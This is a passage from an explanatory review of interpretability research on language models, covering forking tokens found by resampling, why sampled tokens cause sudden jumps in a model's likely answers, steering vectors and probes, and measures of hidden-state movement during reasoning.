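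Work on stories starts from the opposite assumption. *Meandering on Manifolds*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, recorded the states of Llama 3.1 8B at the end of each sentence of a story and fitted a curved surface to them. As the emotional tone changed, the states traced winding paths along the surface. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports that interventions on such representations can steer these paths predictably. But fitting a smooth surface is as much a modelling choice as fitting a set of regimes, and one reading per sentence can't show whether the state passed through the points in between.

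### Finding forks by resampling

Resampling measures how the text so far affects the answers a model might still reach. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, introduced the method with GPT-3.5. They first generated one response by always taking the most probable token. At each position *t*, they then tried every token *w* with a probability of at least 5%, had the model continue 30 times from each, and recorded the final answers. The *outcome distribution* at that position is

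*o*ₜ = Σ_w *p*(*w*) *o*ₜ,w

where *p*(*w*) is the probability of token *w* and *o*ₜ,w is the distribution of answers among the continuations that begin with it. A *forking token* is one whose replacement by another likely token leads to very different answers.

In one example, the model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The outcome distribution was stable at first, with the correct answer, Robin Tunney, the most likely. At the 34th token, the model wrote "Mia", the first name of Mia Sara, and nearly all later continuations gave Mia Sara as the answer. If it wrote "Robin" instead, the outcomes were completely different. Less obvious word choices could also change the outcome. In a mathematics problem, the likely answer depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis or wrote "by".

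A statistical test for sudden changes found at least one in 63% of responses on a task about the last letters of names, 43% on MMLU, 27% on grade-school mathematics and none on coin flips. The researchers also estimated the chance that a response avoids every token that would greatly change its outcomes. This chance is the product of (1 − *h*ₜ) over all positions, where *h*ₜ here means the probability of sampling such a token at position *t*. Its average ranged from 0.13 to 0.33 across the seven tasks. Even if the probability is only 2% at each position, a 100-token response has just a 0.13 chance of avoiding all such tokens.

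Thirty continuations give a noisy estimate, though. If an answer's true share is 0.5, the estimate is typically off by about 0.09, so many small jumps in the curve could be sampling errors. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Forking Fast* on 100 multiple-choice questions with two 8-billion-parameter models, using 200 continuations per branch, and 1,000 for two of the questions. The differences between repeated estimates shrank almost exactly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of continuations, as sampling error should.

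The remaining pattern was long stretches where the outcome distribution was flat or drifted slowly, separated by a few sharp forks. So most of the apparent wavering came from the measurement, but some of the jumps were real. Large jumps did not occur on every question, since the researchers had only 21 questions for analyzing forks that shifted more than 20% of the probability in one step. The responses were also short, at most 400 tokens for the model that the researchers resampled at every token.

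### Why a sampled token can cause a real jump

In an ordinary transformer, a small change in a hidden state causes a small change in the logits, but it can still change which token is chosen. Suppose the model gives "Mia" a probability of 0.6 and "Robin" 0.4. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "Mia" if it is below 0.6 and "Robin" otherwise. If the number is 0.5995, lowering the probability of "Mia" from 0.600 to 0.599 changes the word to "Robin". If the software always picks the most probable token instead, a small change can switch the word when the two probabilities are nearly equal.

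The model then looks up the vector for the chosen token in a table, which has no entry halfway between the two names. After that, the computation is continuous again, but it starts from a different input. An experimenter can interpolate between two hidden states in smaller and smaller steps, but can't subdivide the step from one written token to the next.

Suppose, still with invented numbers, that the model eventually answers "Robin Tunney" 10% of the time after "Mia" and 90% of the time after "Robin". Before the choice, the chance of that answer is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.42. Afterwards it is either 0.1 or 0.9. This jump happens even if the state before the choice represents the 0.42 accurately.

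A monitor could detect that a fork is coming but couldn't predict which branch the model will take, because the random number that selects the token isn't in the hidden state. When tokens are sampled, the expected outcome distribution after the next token equals the current one, so the distribution can't have a predictable trend. The slow drifts in the resampling studies are consistent with this because the original responses always used the most probable token.

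The chosen word also remains available, because every later position can attend to it. In the grid world, Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another that had led to a different move. The model gave the move from the borrowed reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move from the prompt's own decision only 0.13 to 0.17. Replacing the hidden states of the last 12 reasoning tokens at one layer was less effective, redirecting the move as intended in at most 21% of cases. Adding a vector associated with a particular move did no better than adding a random vector.

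*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* reports reversals in a model that reasons without written words, so random word sampling isn't their only source. The study counts a reversal only if one option leads for at least three updates in a row and another later does the same and becomes the final answer. In 72% of these reversals, the abandoned option was the wrong answer most similar in meaning to the question, compared with 25% expected by chance. The model can thus turn away from a superficially attractive answer as its hidden states update.

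### Uncertainty and steering

If a forking token settles the answer, steering should work better before it than after it. *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (Zur, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Llama-3.2 3B. In one problem, the model had to find the profit or loss on a book, and the correct answer was a 3% profit. At the 114th token, the model wrote "loss", and the outcome distribution shifted sharply toward a 3% loss.

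The researchers computed a steering vector from the difference between the average hidden states of responses that ended in the correct answer and those that didn't. Starting at different points in the response, they added the vector, generated ten continuations from each point, and measured how much the share of correct answers rose. The gain was fairly high until "loss" appeared, then fell to nearly zero. Across positions in this response, the logarithm of the gain correlated with the logarithm of the correct answer's original probability at 0.57.

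Zur and colleagues conclude that a model is easiest to steer while it is uncertain. But the result could also come from measuring success as a gain in probability, because the same push in log-odds changes a probability far less near zero than near a tie. The gain would then drop sharply after the fork even if the steering vector worked as well as before. Measuring the gain in log-odds would show whether the states become harder to move. The steering experiment covered only four questions.

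A second experiment tested whether the states contain the outcome distribution itself. On ten mathematics questions, linear probes predicted the distribution with an error of 0.11 from Llama's own states and 0.19 from the states of a Gemma model given the same text. The error measures the distance between the predicted and actual distributions, and always predicting the most common answer gave 0.85. Much of the information is therefore in the text, and Llama's states seem to add some. However, the researchers tested the probes on held-out positions, and neighbouring positions in a response tend to have similar outcomes, so new questions would be a stricter test.

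### Measuring how far the whole state moves

It is also possible to ignore the options and measure how far the state moves. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, use two distances, where *h*ₜˡ is the state at token *t* after layer *l*:

Δ_time = ‖*h*ₜˡ − *h*ₜ₋₁ˡ‖ and Δ_layer = ‖*h*ₜˡ − *h*ₜˡ⁻¹‖

Δ_time compares hidden states at neighbouring tokens in the same layer, and Δ_layer compares them at neighbouring layers for the same token. The summary score, StALT, averages Δ_time over the whole response and gives more weight to layers with a large Δ_layer. Because the weights come from a softmax, one or two layers can dominate the score. A layer that moves the state 5 units further than another counts about 148 times as much.

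In reasoning models, correct responses tended to have higher scores, especially in mathematics and science. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, a randomly chosen correct response scored higher than an incorrect one 69% to 78% of the time in three Qwen3 models. Ranking responses by token count, with shorter ones higher, did about as well (70% to 78%). In one of these models, the score still predicted correctness among responses of similar length, so it isn't only a measure of length.

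None of this identifies a particular flip, because StALT gives one number for a whole response. The distances used to compute it are available for every token and layer, but they don't include the direction of movement. If a state moves 50 units in total but only 5 units along the direction that separates two options, the change in preference accounts for 1% of the squared distance. Δ_time also compares positions that usually hold different words, so a comma after a noun can produce a large movement while the preferred answer stays the same.

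To study a flip with these measures, researchers would have to split each movement into a part along the option subspace and a remainder, then compare the movement with those at similar tokens where the preference didn't change. A large movement along the option subspace would suggest that the preference had jumped. If only the remainder were large, the model might just have started a new kind of sentence.
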